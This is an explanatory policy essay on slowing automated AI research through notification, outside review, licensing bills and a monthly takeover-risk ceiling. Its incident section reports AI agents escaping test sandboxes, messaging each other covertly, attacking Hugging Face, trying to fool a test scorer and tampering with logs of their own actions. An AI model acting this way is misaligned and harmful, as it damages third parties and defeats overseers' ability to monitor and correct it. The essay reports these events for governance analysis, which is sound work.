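# Measures short of a full halt for slowing automated AI research

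## What is being slowed, and what would count as slowing it?

Automated AI research means using AI systems to do the work that produces better AI systems, such as writing code, running experiments, preparing training data and choosing what to try next. Frontier companies, the few that build the most capable models, already give much of this work to their own models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code by May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. How much this speeds up research is a separate question, and less settled. The concern is that better models speed up research, which produces better models sooner, and that this feedback loop could become too fast for the people overseeing it to follow.

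On 28 July 2026, employees of the frontier companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 within the week. The programmer Simon Willison noted then that the signatories included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki.

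Pacing means deliberately controlling how fast frontier AI capabilities advance, without necessarily stopping them. The letter's premise, quoted in Fortune (2026), is that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace the whole frontier. The letter does not yet ask anyone to slow down. Competition helps explain why the signatories turned to a government. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes AI leaders coming to agree that progress may soon require a slowdown and that no single lab can risk slowing down alone.

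There are roughly three positions in the debate around the letter: pace AI progress, pause it now, or set no limit yet. Supporters of pacing would restrict some of the inputs or activities behind AI progress and let the rest continue. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, drafted proposals of this kind within about a week, and its *How to pace the US frontier* holds that the federal government could impose a first version with little setup. In September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to agree immediately on a pacing framework among themselves (New York State Assembly, 2026).

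The case for pausing now is largely practical. A flat ban on improving frontier models is simple, so a government could enforce it before working out more detailed rules. The AI Futures Project lists such a pause as its first option, but only as a stopgap until rules that let training resume are ready.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, would not set a limit yet. It finds the letter's word "pacing" vague and says delay would reduce growth and postpone cures. Its 23 recommendations are for preparation, through more reporting by companies, more expertise in government and better technology for checking compliance. Fist and Khan, who work there, worry more that a government will react late and badly under public pressure, for instance by banning data centres outright, than that it will do nothing.

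Much of the disagreement is about when to start slowing. A government that waits for an agreed danger point may change its mind in the meantime, or may recognise the point only after worse ones have passed. But if it starts early, much of the delay comes while systems are weaker, when extra time may be less useful. How much this matters depends on how the feedback loop in automated AI research works and how strong it is.

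### The feedback loop

One turn of the loop goes like this:

1. Researchers, human and AI, come up with changes to how the company builds models and write the code to test them.
2. They run experiments, which take computing power ("compute"). Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments and only 10% on final training runs.
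3. The ideas that work raise software efficiency: the company needs less compute to reach a given level of capability. By one simple measure, matching the 2019 model GPT-2, the compute required fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.
4. A training run combines the better algorithms with training compute and data to produce a better model. Long runs can take three months or more.
5. The company puts the new model to work internally, where it joins step 1 as labour.

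Step 5 closes the loop, because a better model can add to research either by being smarter or by being cheaper to run, which lets the company run more copies. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, and that an AI system uses about 500,000 tokens to do what would take a human researcher a working day. At that rate, OpenAI's systems could do the daily work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while frontier companies employ thousands of human researchers. The estimate assumes AI systems that match experts at AI research and cost no more to run than today's.

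Other loops are slower. AI can help design chips, but factories take years to build. Better models also earn more money, which buys more compute, and Cunningham and colleagues treat this economic loop separately. The software loop gets most of the attention because a company can put an improved model back into research almost at once. This loop could also be narrow, with AI getting much better at optimising AI while improving less at other work.

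Several things slow the loop even without any policy. Easy ideas run out, experiments need compute, training needs data, some research tasks are hard to automate, and training runs can take a long time. The evidence on how much each factor matters is limited. Chan and colleagues found little or no direct data on hard-to-automate tasks or slow processes.

### The growth law

Economists have a standard equation for research of this sort, and Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies it to software. In words, the growth rate of software efficiency equals research effort divided by a difficulty term, and the difficulty term rises as software improves. In symbols:

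(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × E^λ / A^β

Here A is software efficiency, E is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much progress a larger effort produces, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find.

If effort stays fixed, growth slows because A keeps rising in the denominator. This is normal in research, and industries from farming to semiconductors have needed ever more researchers to keep progress steady. Automation changes the numerator. If AI does all the research and the effective workforce grows in proportion to software efficiency, then E = kA for some constant k, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth still slows if λ is smaller than β, but if λ is larger, each improvement makes the next one come faster.

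Chan and colleagues set λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages of earlier estimates for three subfields of AI, and assume that software efficiency initially doubles every 4.5 months. Under these assumptions, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, and after about 17 months progress is ten times faster than at the start.

This striking result rests on shaky inputs. The calculation ignores possible shortages of compute or data. In two of the three subfields, the 90% interval for λ/β also extends below 1, the value at which acceleration stops. The historical data come from years when compute was growing fast, so some progress attributed to better software may have come from more chips, in which case the true ratio is lower. Most estimates also ignore improvements that companies make to a model after its main training, which is an error in the other direction. It seems that full automation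 could produce a runaway loop, but that nobody has the data to say whether it would.

For the present, with humans still in the loop, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three responses together:

- how fast software efficiency grows relative to research effort, which they put at about 1
- how much capability rises with software efficiency, which they put at about 6.5
- how much research effort rises when models become more capable, which is the big unknown

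For the loop to keep accelerating without more people or chips from outside, 6.5 times the gain in research productivity per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, has to exceed 1. Each point therefore has to raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Frontier models currently gain around 15 points a year. The back-of-the-envelope figure for the period since coding agents arrived is a 9% productivity gain per point.

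By that estimate, the loop adds to progress but does not yet sustain an acceleration by itself. The gap between 9 and 15 is too uncertain to rely on heavily. The calibration assumes that research effort triples each year, while OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The 9% also appears to be rising. Two of the paper's authors write in a note published by METR (2026) that they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

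Because the three responses are multiplied together, a measure that halves any one of them halves the strength of the whole loop.

### Research elasticity

How much a limit on an input slows research depends on research elasticity, the percentage change in research speed for a 1 percent change in that input. At an elasticity of 0.5, speed is proportional to the square root of the input, so a quarter of the compute gives half the speed.

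This has an unwelcome consequence for mild measures. At the same elasticity, taking away 10% of a company's research compute slows it by only about 5%. Kept up for a year, that costs the company less than three weeks of progress. To gain six months in a year, a regulator would have to take away three quarters of the compute. (These sums ignore the feedback. In a strong loop the losses would compound, since each better model would also arrive later.)

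Nobody outside the companies knows the real figure. Spending data could provide an estimate, because a company that spends its research budget efficiently will spend on each input in proportion to how much that input contributes. An input's share of spending should therefore roughly equal its elasticity. But Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on what companies spend on running AI researchers, and an earlier attempt to estimate how far labour can replace experiment compute was inconclusive.

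The figure will probably change, too. A cut in compute reduces the number of experiments a laboratory can run. When AI systems do the research, it also reduces the number of researchers, so compute should matter more as automation advances. Deep cuts may also slow research more than the square-root rule implies, if ideas accumulate with no compute to test them. An elasticity measured today from small changes is therefore a weak guide to the effect of a large cut made later.

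### Milestones and the AI Futures Model

Pacing needs some way to describe how far along the loop is. Three milestones recur in the literature, all from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025):

- **Automated Coder**: AI that fully automates software engineering in AI development. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a more vivid version, in which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work.
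- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR)**: AI that fully automates AI research. Besides coding it needs "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from them, at the level of the best human researcher.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI)**: AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive work.

"Takeoff" below means the period from Automated Coder to TED-AI. In August 2026, the forecasters' median dates for Automated Coder ranged from 2027 to 2030. They use a full-speed takeoff of 1.5 years as an illustration.

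The AI Futures Model is a computer simulation of the loop and the source of many of the available estimates of how much delay a given measure would cause. It combines coding labour with experiment compute to get a rate of experiments, multiplies that rate by research taste to get research effort, and feeds the effort into the growth law above. An August 2026 update by the AI Futures Project added a simulation of the leading model's training run. Before the update, a software improvement raised capability immediately. Now the simulated company has to train a model before it benefits, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely and lets the modellers test policies that take compute away from AI development.

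Data support only some of the model's parameters, and its developers acknowledge that the rest are intuitive guesses. The forecasts have shifted accordingly. The December 2025 version put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model, mostly because of changes to the modelling and only partly because of new evidence. Over the next three months Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the developers, moved his median for Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He has also written that he trusts the model less on the speed of takeoff than on dates, and the speed of takeoff matters most for pacing.

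An estimate of delay compares two runs of the simulation, one with the policy and one without. Both runs use the same guesses, so the gap between their dates may be less sensitive to those guesses than either date is, but it still depends on them. The run without the policy also assumes that progress is as fast as technically feasible. If something else would have slowed the companies anyway, the policy adds less delay than estimated.

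### Slowing the loop and recording it

An alert level is one step on a scale of rising alarm, with set actions attached. At a low level, a company might have to tell a regulator how it uses AI in its own research. At a higher level, it might have to keep a new model out of that research for some months. A full halt, at the top of the scale, stops all capability research, which is any work that makes models more capable, including experiments, data generation and training. Measures short of a full halt let some of that work continue, under conditions or with fewer resources.

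A slowdown and a pause sometimes differ only in a number. One AI Futures Project proposal would require companies to use at least 70% of their compute to run finished models for outside customers. Raising that minimum to 100% would turn the same rule into a pause. Even then, a little progress would continue, since engineers could still find more efficient ways to run existing models.

The growth law suggests a test for all such measures. A measure slows the loop only if it does at least one of these things:

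- It cuts an input, such as compute, data, human researchers or AI researchers. A rule that moves compute from experiments to customers does this. So, more slowly, does anything that reduces the money available for compute.
- It makes the inputs less productive, so that the same people and chips achieve less. An obligation to use safer but less efficient training methods would have this effect.
- It delays a better model's return to research. An example is a rule that only models which finished training at least nine months ago may do AI research.

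The limit also has to bind. A compute cap set above what a company already uses does not reduce its compute. Even a rule that looks strict on paper may have almost no net effect if the company can easily replace the lost input with another.

Any other measure only provides information about how fast the loop is going, and slows nothing unless somebody acts on that information. Chan and colleagues make a similar distinction in their advice to policymakers, with visibility into automated research as one priority and ways to steer and constrain it as another. Their suggestions for visibility include reports on the share of research contributions that come from AI systems and on how quickly algorithms are improving. A company could file all of these reports while its research continued to accelerate.

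Information still has some value. The AI Futures Project wants the government to measure frontier capabilities and raise or lower its compute minimums in response. A worrying result would change nothing inside a company until an official raised the minimum, so the delay depends on whether that official has the legal power to do so and how long the decision takes.

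## Does notifying a regulator slow research?

A notification rule requires a company to tell an authority about certain events, such as starting a large training run or losing control of a model. The company keeps its chips, data and researchers, and can carry on working while the authority reads the notice. By the test above, such a rule only creates a record, though it could slow research indirectly if somebody acts on the notice or the company has to wait after filing.

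### What companies must report

The most detailed rules concern incidents. Under California's SB 53, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The deadline is 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The report can be very short. According to the statutory text published by Counsel Stack, it must include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model.

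New York's RAISE Act copies much of this but allows only 72 hours to report. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, a unit of the European Commission. The EU's voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines, which The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* gives as five days for a cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

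Only the EU requires notice of a large training run. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model's training compute passes 10^25 operations, or after the company knows that it will. The company can keep training in the meantime. Frontier models passed that level years ago, so the Commission usually learns little from the notice beyond the fact that a frontier company is training another frontier model.

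Reports on internal use are the most relevant to the feedback loop. Every three months, large developers must send California a confidential summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. Companies must also publish a safety framework that covers internal deployment, including the risk that models evade internal oversight (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). But neither state law requires any disclosure specific to automated research, according to the Institute for Progress, so a company could comply in full without revealing how much of its research AI systems do.

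The AI Incident Reporting Act, a federal bill from June 2026, would go further by requiring a report when an internal model, unprompted, shows that it can materially accelerate or automate AI research.

All of this is hard to check. According to ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), California has no systematic way to verify compliance and has to rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

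### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software. The models had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's products and worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers without internet access. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 test problems, and many of these may have had no solution.

AI agents, which are running copies of a model that can take actions, found flaws in a service for downloading software and used the service to reach the internet and leave one another messages. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model did most of this. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated at OpenAI's request, found that about 700 agents took part (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack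 on Hugging Face*). The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

Most of the following dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026):

- Late May: an OpenAI team notices an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access. The leaders who handle the next event do not grasp the significance of this.
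- 5 July: OpenAI opens a security incident after the agents' activity crashes the download service. It later rebuilds the service and resumes testing.
- 11 to 13 July: the attack on Hugging Face peaks.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it. It also reports the attack to local police, before it knows whose models are responsible.
- 17 July: OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data.
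- 19 July: a security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the tests.
- 20 July: OpenAI connects its agents to the attack.
- 21 July: OpenAI tells Hugging Face and the public.

Herbosch (2026) says in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI also informed the EU's AI Office. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, a repost of uncertain origin, quotes a Commission official confirming on 31 July that OpenAI did so before publication.

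In California, OpenAI apparently had no duty to report the incident. State officials said it fell below SB 53's threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). New York's law was not yet in force. Its sponsor, Alex Bores, says that the version the legislature first passed would have covered the incident, but that the governor signed a weaker one after companies lobbied against the original.

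*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why the threshold is so hard to reach. California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident using the same four categories. Three require actual harm, with bodily injury as the minimum. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

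When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR and Redwood later found that the agents had put a lot of work into tampering with logs of their own actions, which makes it easier to argue that they were deceptive. The condition about catastrophic risk is still a problem, because a company has to judge how serious an event was before anyone has to report it.

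OpenAI did stop some research. It locked away the weights of the main model involved and paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. It also moved staff to security and safety work. On 26 August, more than five weeks after the alert, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, although smaller-scale training continued. OpenAI writes that the work came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research", but does not say how long the delays were.

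OpenAI chose to pause on its own, apparently because of the incident and partly out of concern about the abilities of its next model, Astra. There is no sign that a regulator asked for the pause or that any reporting duty led to it.

A faster reporting deadline would not have protected Hugging Face either. The deadline is counted from when the company discovers an incident, and OpenAI made the connection a week after the attack peaked. Better monitoring might have helped. OpenAI estimates that its current system for reading models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The company now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

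The company may sometimes not notice an incident. Outside researchers discovered that OpenAI agents had been passing messages to one another on a dormant German wiki, writing about 18,000 posts over two months. OpenAI eventually filed an EU incident report, but the Commission would not say when.

### How a notice could slow research indirectly

The most promising way for a report to slow research is to give an authority grounds to act. This has begun to happen in Europe, where the Commission gained enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. By mid-October, its AI Office had formally requested information from OpenAI and from Anthropic, which had disclosed a break-in by one of its models. The office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews.

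One result of reporting was therefore a demand for more information. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office can use three powers in sequence, starting with information requests. It can then evaluate a model and, under Article 93, require the provider to take safety measures or withdraw the model from the market. Withdrawal would directly reduce sales, but a company could keep using the model for its own research. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover.

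It is also unclear how far these powers extend to models that a company never sells. The duties in Article 55 begin when a model goes on the market, and the main model in the Hugging Face attack never did. Herbosch argues that the incident was reportable anyway but that future ones may not be.

Acting on a report takes more steps in California. The Office of Emergency Services or the attorney general may pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature and the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). One of those recipients would then have to find a legal power to use.

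Reporting duties might also change how companies behave before anything goes wrong. A company that expects to explain its failures may monitor its agents more closely, which uses compute and staff that could have gone to research. It also has less to gain from hiding problems if the law punishes false statements and protects whistleblowers. But Arnold and Llerena warn that if a company only has to report the risk assessments it makes, and no law sets a minimum standard for them, it has a reason to make fewer or worse ones. SB 53's request for a summary of "any" internal-use assessment seems to have this weakness, although a company's published framework does commit it to some assessments.

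The last way notification could slow research is by taking up staff time, but this effect is tiny. If 20 of a company's 2,000 research staff did nothing but write reports, the company would lose 1% of its human research labour. At a research elasticity of 0.5 for that labour, it would lose less than two days of progress a year. Most of the people who write such reports are probably not researchers anyway.

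### Filing and then waiting

Notifying a regulator slows research when the company must wait for some time after filing before taking its next step. The regulator then gets the information in time to affect the outcome, and the company loses time even if the regulator does nothing.

Under the US Hart–Scott–Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, then usually wait 30 days before completing it. If officials ask for more documents, the wait normally runs until 30 days after the companies supply them. Officials need a court to block a merger, but not to delay it for this long. A merger has a definite completion date, so it is easy to tell whether the companies waited. AI research has no obvious equivalent, so a regulator would have to choose a step to hold up.

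How much a 30-day notice period slows research depends heavily on whether it starts before or after training. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so they could file 30 days before a run while still preparing the data, and might lose no time. A wait that begins when training ends is harder to absorb, particularly if the filing has to include test results from the finished model. It would keep the better model out of research for 30 days. If a new generation of models arrived every six months, that would lengthen the time between generations by at most a sixth. The real effect would be smaller, because people and older models would go on working.

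None of the three laws imposes this kind of wait. Proposals for such a wait include filing a model's fingerprint (a short code computed from its weights) with an auditor who can later confirm the model's age. Some bills in Congress would give the government power to block a model.

### The case for transparency anyway

The Institute for Progress does not claim that reporting would slow research. It wants policies that have few downsides, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research proves less dangerous than people fear. Transparency fits that description fairly well. Better data would let outsiders forecast AI progress and help scientists work on safety and security, whether or not automated research leads to runaway progress. If the risk proves low, companies will have lost some staff time and secrecy, whereas a limit would have reduced the research they could do.

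The institute recommends that companies voluntarily publish much more about how they automate research: which tasks they give to AI, how often humans review the work, how far internal models are ahead of public ones, and how they divide their compute. It presents this as a return to an older norm, since OpenAI published details of GPT-3's design and training data in 2020. It also recommends that Congress require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research, report incidents, protect whistleblowers, and publish the documents that describe how models should behave.

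The weak point of the institute's plan is that reporting is voluntary for the figures that would best show the speed of the loop, and a company that is pulling ahead has the most reason to withhold them. Publishing technical details could also speed the loop up slightly by helping rivals. The institute thinks this risk is manageable because the leading companies probably know most of the general findings already and would be allowed to withhold particular breakthroughs.

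A more serious objection is that reports would arrive too late in a fast takeoff. If progress were ten times faster, as in the calculation by Chan and colleagues, software efficiency would double about every two weeks. A quarterly summary would then cover more than six doublings, even without further acceleration. An incident report filed on California's 15-day deadline would be about one doubling out of date.

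The regulator also has to read the report and decide what to do. Twelve weeks passed between OpenAI's public disclosure in July and the news that the AI Office had sent its requests, enough time for about six more doublings at the faster pace. The office had 36 people when its powers took effect, according to The Next Web.

These figures depend on a feedback loop that may never become that strong. At today's pace, a quarterly report is less than one doubling old, which is late but still useful. That is a reason to start collecting reports early, while officials have time to learn what normal progress looks like. The law could require a report after each set gain in capability, so that reports came more often as research sped up. But officials would not read them any faster, so they would need to decide in advance what action a given report would trigger.

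## When does outside review hold research back?

A law can settle this in advance by making a company's next step depend on a review by someone outside the company. How much time the company loses depends on what it has to wait for. Outside review comes in roughly three strengths:

- **Published opinion**: the reviewer examines a model or a company and publishes the findings. The company keeps working in the meantime and may ignore the result.
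- **Required assessment**: the company may not take a certain step, such as releasing a model, until a reviewer has assessed it. A bad result does not stop the company, but the company loses the time the assessment takes.
- **Blocking assessment**: the company may take the step only if it passes. If it fails, it also loses however long it needs to fix the problem.

Publishing an outside reviewer's opinion does not by itself slow research. METR and Redwood's independent, detailed investigation of the Hugging Face incident came out in late August, about six weeks after the attack. By then, OpenAI had paused some of its training for its own reasons.

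Mandatory assessments that block a step until they are complete delay only that step, which is usually public release. While a company waits for permission to sell a model, it can still use the model to write code and run experiments for the model's successor, so the feedback loop continues. To slow the loop, a review has to come before a step inside it, such as starting a training run or using a new model for research.

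Even then, the delay may be small if the company's other work continues. In a rough example, Anthropic recently chose to put off pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The rest of its research continued. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is a little higher. A compulsory review that held up one training run for six weeks would presumably cause a similar delay, though reviewing every run would add up to more.

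### What reviewers can see

A reviewer can only judge what the company reveals. The AI Futures Project lists several levels of access. At the lowest, the reviewer reads what the company has published. With more access, the reviewer can ask the company a set of questions or run benchmarks on its models. The next levels give the reviewer an employee's access to internal systems, then a place inside the company. A reviewer might also directly measure how the company uses its compute, for example with devices that monitor network traffic, although this could expose customers' data.

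Most existing reviews are near the bottom of this range. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR, which evaluates AI models and companies, got benchmark results and answers to high-level questions. Many companies have begun giving METR information they used to keep private, such as how they divide their compute and whether their training pushed models to look safer than they are. But the report gives no numerical estimate of risk, so a regulator could not use it to enforce a numerical limit. METR has had something closer to an employee's access at Anthropic.

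An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with roughly an employee's access. Embedding is attractive because the evaluator can watch decisions as people make them. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) compares this to the Pentagon's practice of stationing staff in weapons contractors' plants to oversee the work. It says that in AI, by contrast, outside researchers typically arrive only after something has gone wrong.

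The idea has spread quickly. In a September essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedded evaluators. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, wrote the same month that the law should require independent monitors at all the companies (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff, 2026). Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, and a White House accord on superintelligence recommends similar steps across the industry. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

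An embedded evaluator who can only write reports sees much more than an outside reviewer, but still provides the weakest kind of review. Before the July incident, an embedded evaluator might have pressed OpenAI's leaders harder about the early warning in May, but could not have stopped the tests without the authority to do so.

Embedded evaluators may be more useful for checking compliance with other measures. Someone has to examine internal records to confirm that a company keeps to a limit on research compute or is not using a forbidden model for research. The AI Futures Project relies on such auditors for nearly all its proposals.

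Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, doubts that even embedded evaluators could keep up if AI systems were rapidly building their successors. AI auditors could help with the reading, and they can protect trade secrets better than people can because a company can shut them down and wipe their memory when the audit ends. But the evaluators would need to know that the AI auditors are reliable, and reliability is part of what they are trying to assess in the company's own models.

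### Amodei's principles

Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes five principles for federal legislation. Two concern the speed of progress, including a waiting period before a new model may help build better ones. The other three concern review:

- Companies should assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or deploying it internally, covering alignment, monitoring and security. They should also publicly disclose serious incidents involving the model.
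- Government agencies, or organisations that the government licenses, should test frontier models. This would be compulsory.
- Embedded evaluators should judge whether a company's safety practices are adequate and check that they work as the company describes.

Amodei also wants the government to be able to block commercial releases, internal training and internal deployment that "present an unacceptable risk to the public". A defined administrative process would guard against arbitrary or secret decisions.

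These principles cover internal work, which matters most for the feedback loop. A company would face an assessment twice in each turn of the loop, when training begins and when the new model goes into use. It would lose almost no time if it could finish its own assessment during training, but if it had to wait for the government's tests, the delay would be at least as long as the tests take.

The blocking power is broader than the one in a draft bill that Anthropic was showing to members of Congress weeks earlier. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), that bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack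 or a model evading its developer's controls.

*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) says that Anthropic's draft bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. A test of imminent harm also fits automated research badly. A model that doubles the speed of research may not be about to hurt anyone, but it brings forward a later model that might, and the test would probably miss this danger until the later model existed. A test of "unacceptable risk" leaves officials room to act sooner, although they would have to defend a vaguer judgement.

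Lifland supports all three review principles and, with less enthusiasm, the blocking power. Lifland argues that nobody can avoid contested judgement calls in the current state of risk assessment, but that the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, but none had become law. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in who does the testing and how far the government's powers go.

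**The FRONTIER Act** is the least prescriptive. The original version, sponsored in July by Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, included independent audits and uniform national standards meant to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). OpenAI endorsed that version's outside reviews, CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who had worked on it with Obernolte, has since put forward a revised bill without him. It would have independent organisations evaluate the models but would set no binding federal safety standards for the models to meet.

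**The MONITOR Act**, which Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require a company to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would again do the checking. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law. The main difference from a simple power to block is that a company without a licence would have to wait, even if officials had found nothing wrong.

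**The SAFE AI Act** goes furthest of the three and is the only one with a Republican backer, Celeste Maloy, who released a discussion draft on 2 December with Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

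Only the SAFE AI Act clearly puts a review inside the feedback loop. A licence to release a model, as in MONITOR, does not by itself stop the company from using the model for research first. The SAFE draft also goes further than review by letting CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards, make companies set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs to development. CAISI could also require a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

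The weakness of the SAFE draft is its timetable. Most of its measures would start only 18 months after passage, which means July 2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027. The AI Futures Project's illustration of a full-speed takeoff also lasts 18 months. If takeoff began soon after the vote and went at that speed, it would be over by the time the evaluators had their full powers.

The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. But Congresswoman Sara Jacobs describes this as a targeted power for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). It would probably cover a repeat of the Hugging Face attack. It is less clear that it would cover a laboratory where research was getting faster every month but nothing had yet gone wrong. So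 for the first year and a half, the government might be able to stop a dangerous model but not slow the research that produces the next one.

Relying on existing law might not be much quicker than passing a new statute. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objects that federal rulemaking routinely takes 12 to 24 months, and that companies can then sue and a single district judge can freeze the rule.

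### A ceiling on monthly risk

A law that lets officials block "unacceptable" risk leaves open how much risk is acceptable. The AI Futures Project proposes a numerical limit. The government would appoint several outside risk assessors and give them the same access as an employee at each frontier company. Each assessor would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period, such as the next month, leads to an irreversible AI takeover. The regulator would combine these estimates into a weighted average, using the same weights for each company, and require the company to keep its average below the limit.

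The assessors would base their estimates partly on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity's risk is acceptably low. The company would make the argument and the assessors would look for flaws in it. To get a low estimate, a company might need plans for what to do if a training run produces a more capable model than expected, or for catching a model that is trying to get unmonitored access to a data centre. The assessors would also have to believe that managers would follow the plans.

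The project's example ceiling on risk is roughly 1% per company per month, which it worked back from a total. It assumes that a full-speed takeoff would carry a 75% chance of AI takeover, and that a safety-case regime could reduce this to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China.

The arithmetic is short. If each company has a 1% chance of causing a takeover in a month, it has a 99% chance of getting through the month safely. Three companies working for 17 months make 51 company-months. The chance of getting through all of them is 0.99 multiplied by itself 51 times:

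1 − 0.99^(3 × 17) = 1 − 0.99^51 ≈ 1 − 0.60 = 40%

Reversing the same calculation gives the monthly risk for the takeoff without limits. A 75% risk spread evenly over three companies and 18 months is about 2.5% per company per month, so the ceiling would cut the monthly risk by a little more than half.

These risks are enormous by the standards of any other industry. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows at most a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A 1% monthly risk is about 14,000 times as high per hour, and the possible failures include human extinction. The project notes this disparity and says that even 1% might be extremely hard to achieve when everything is changing so fast. Amodei is far more optimistic and writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026) criticizes him in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*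 for asserting this without arguing for it.

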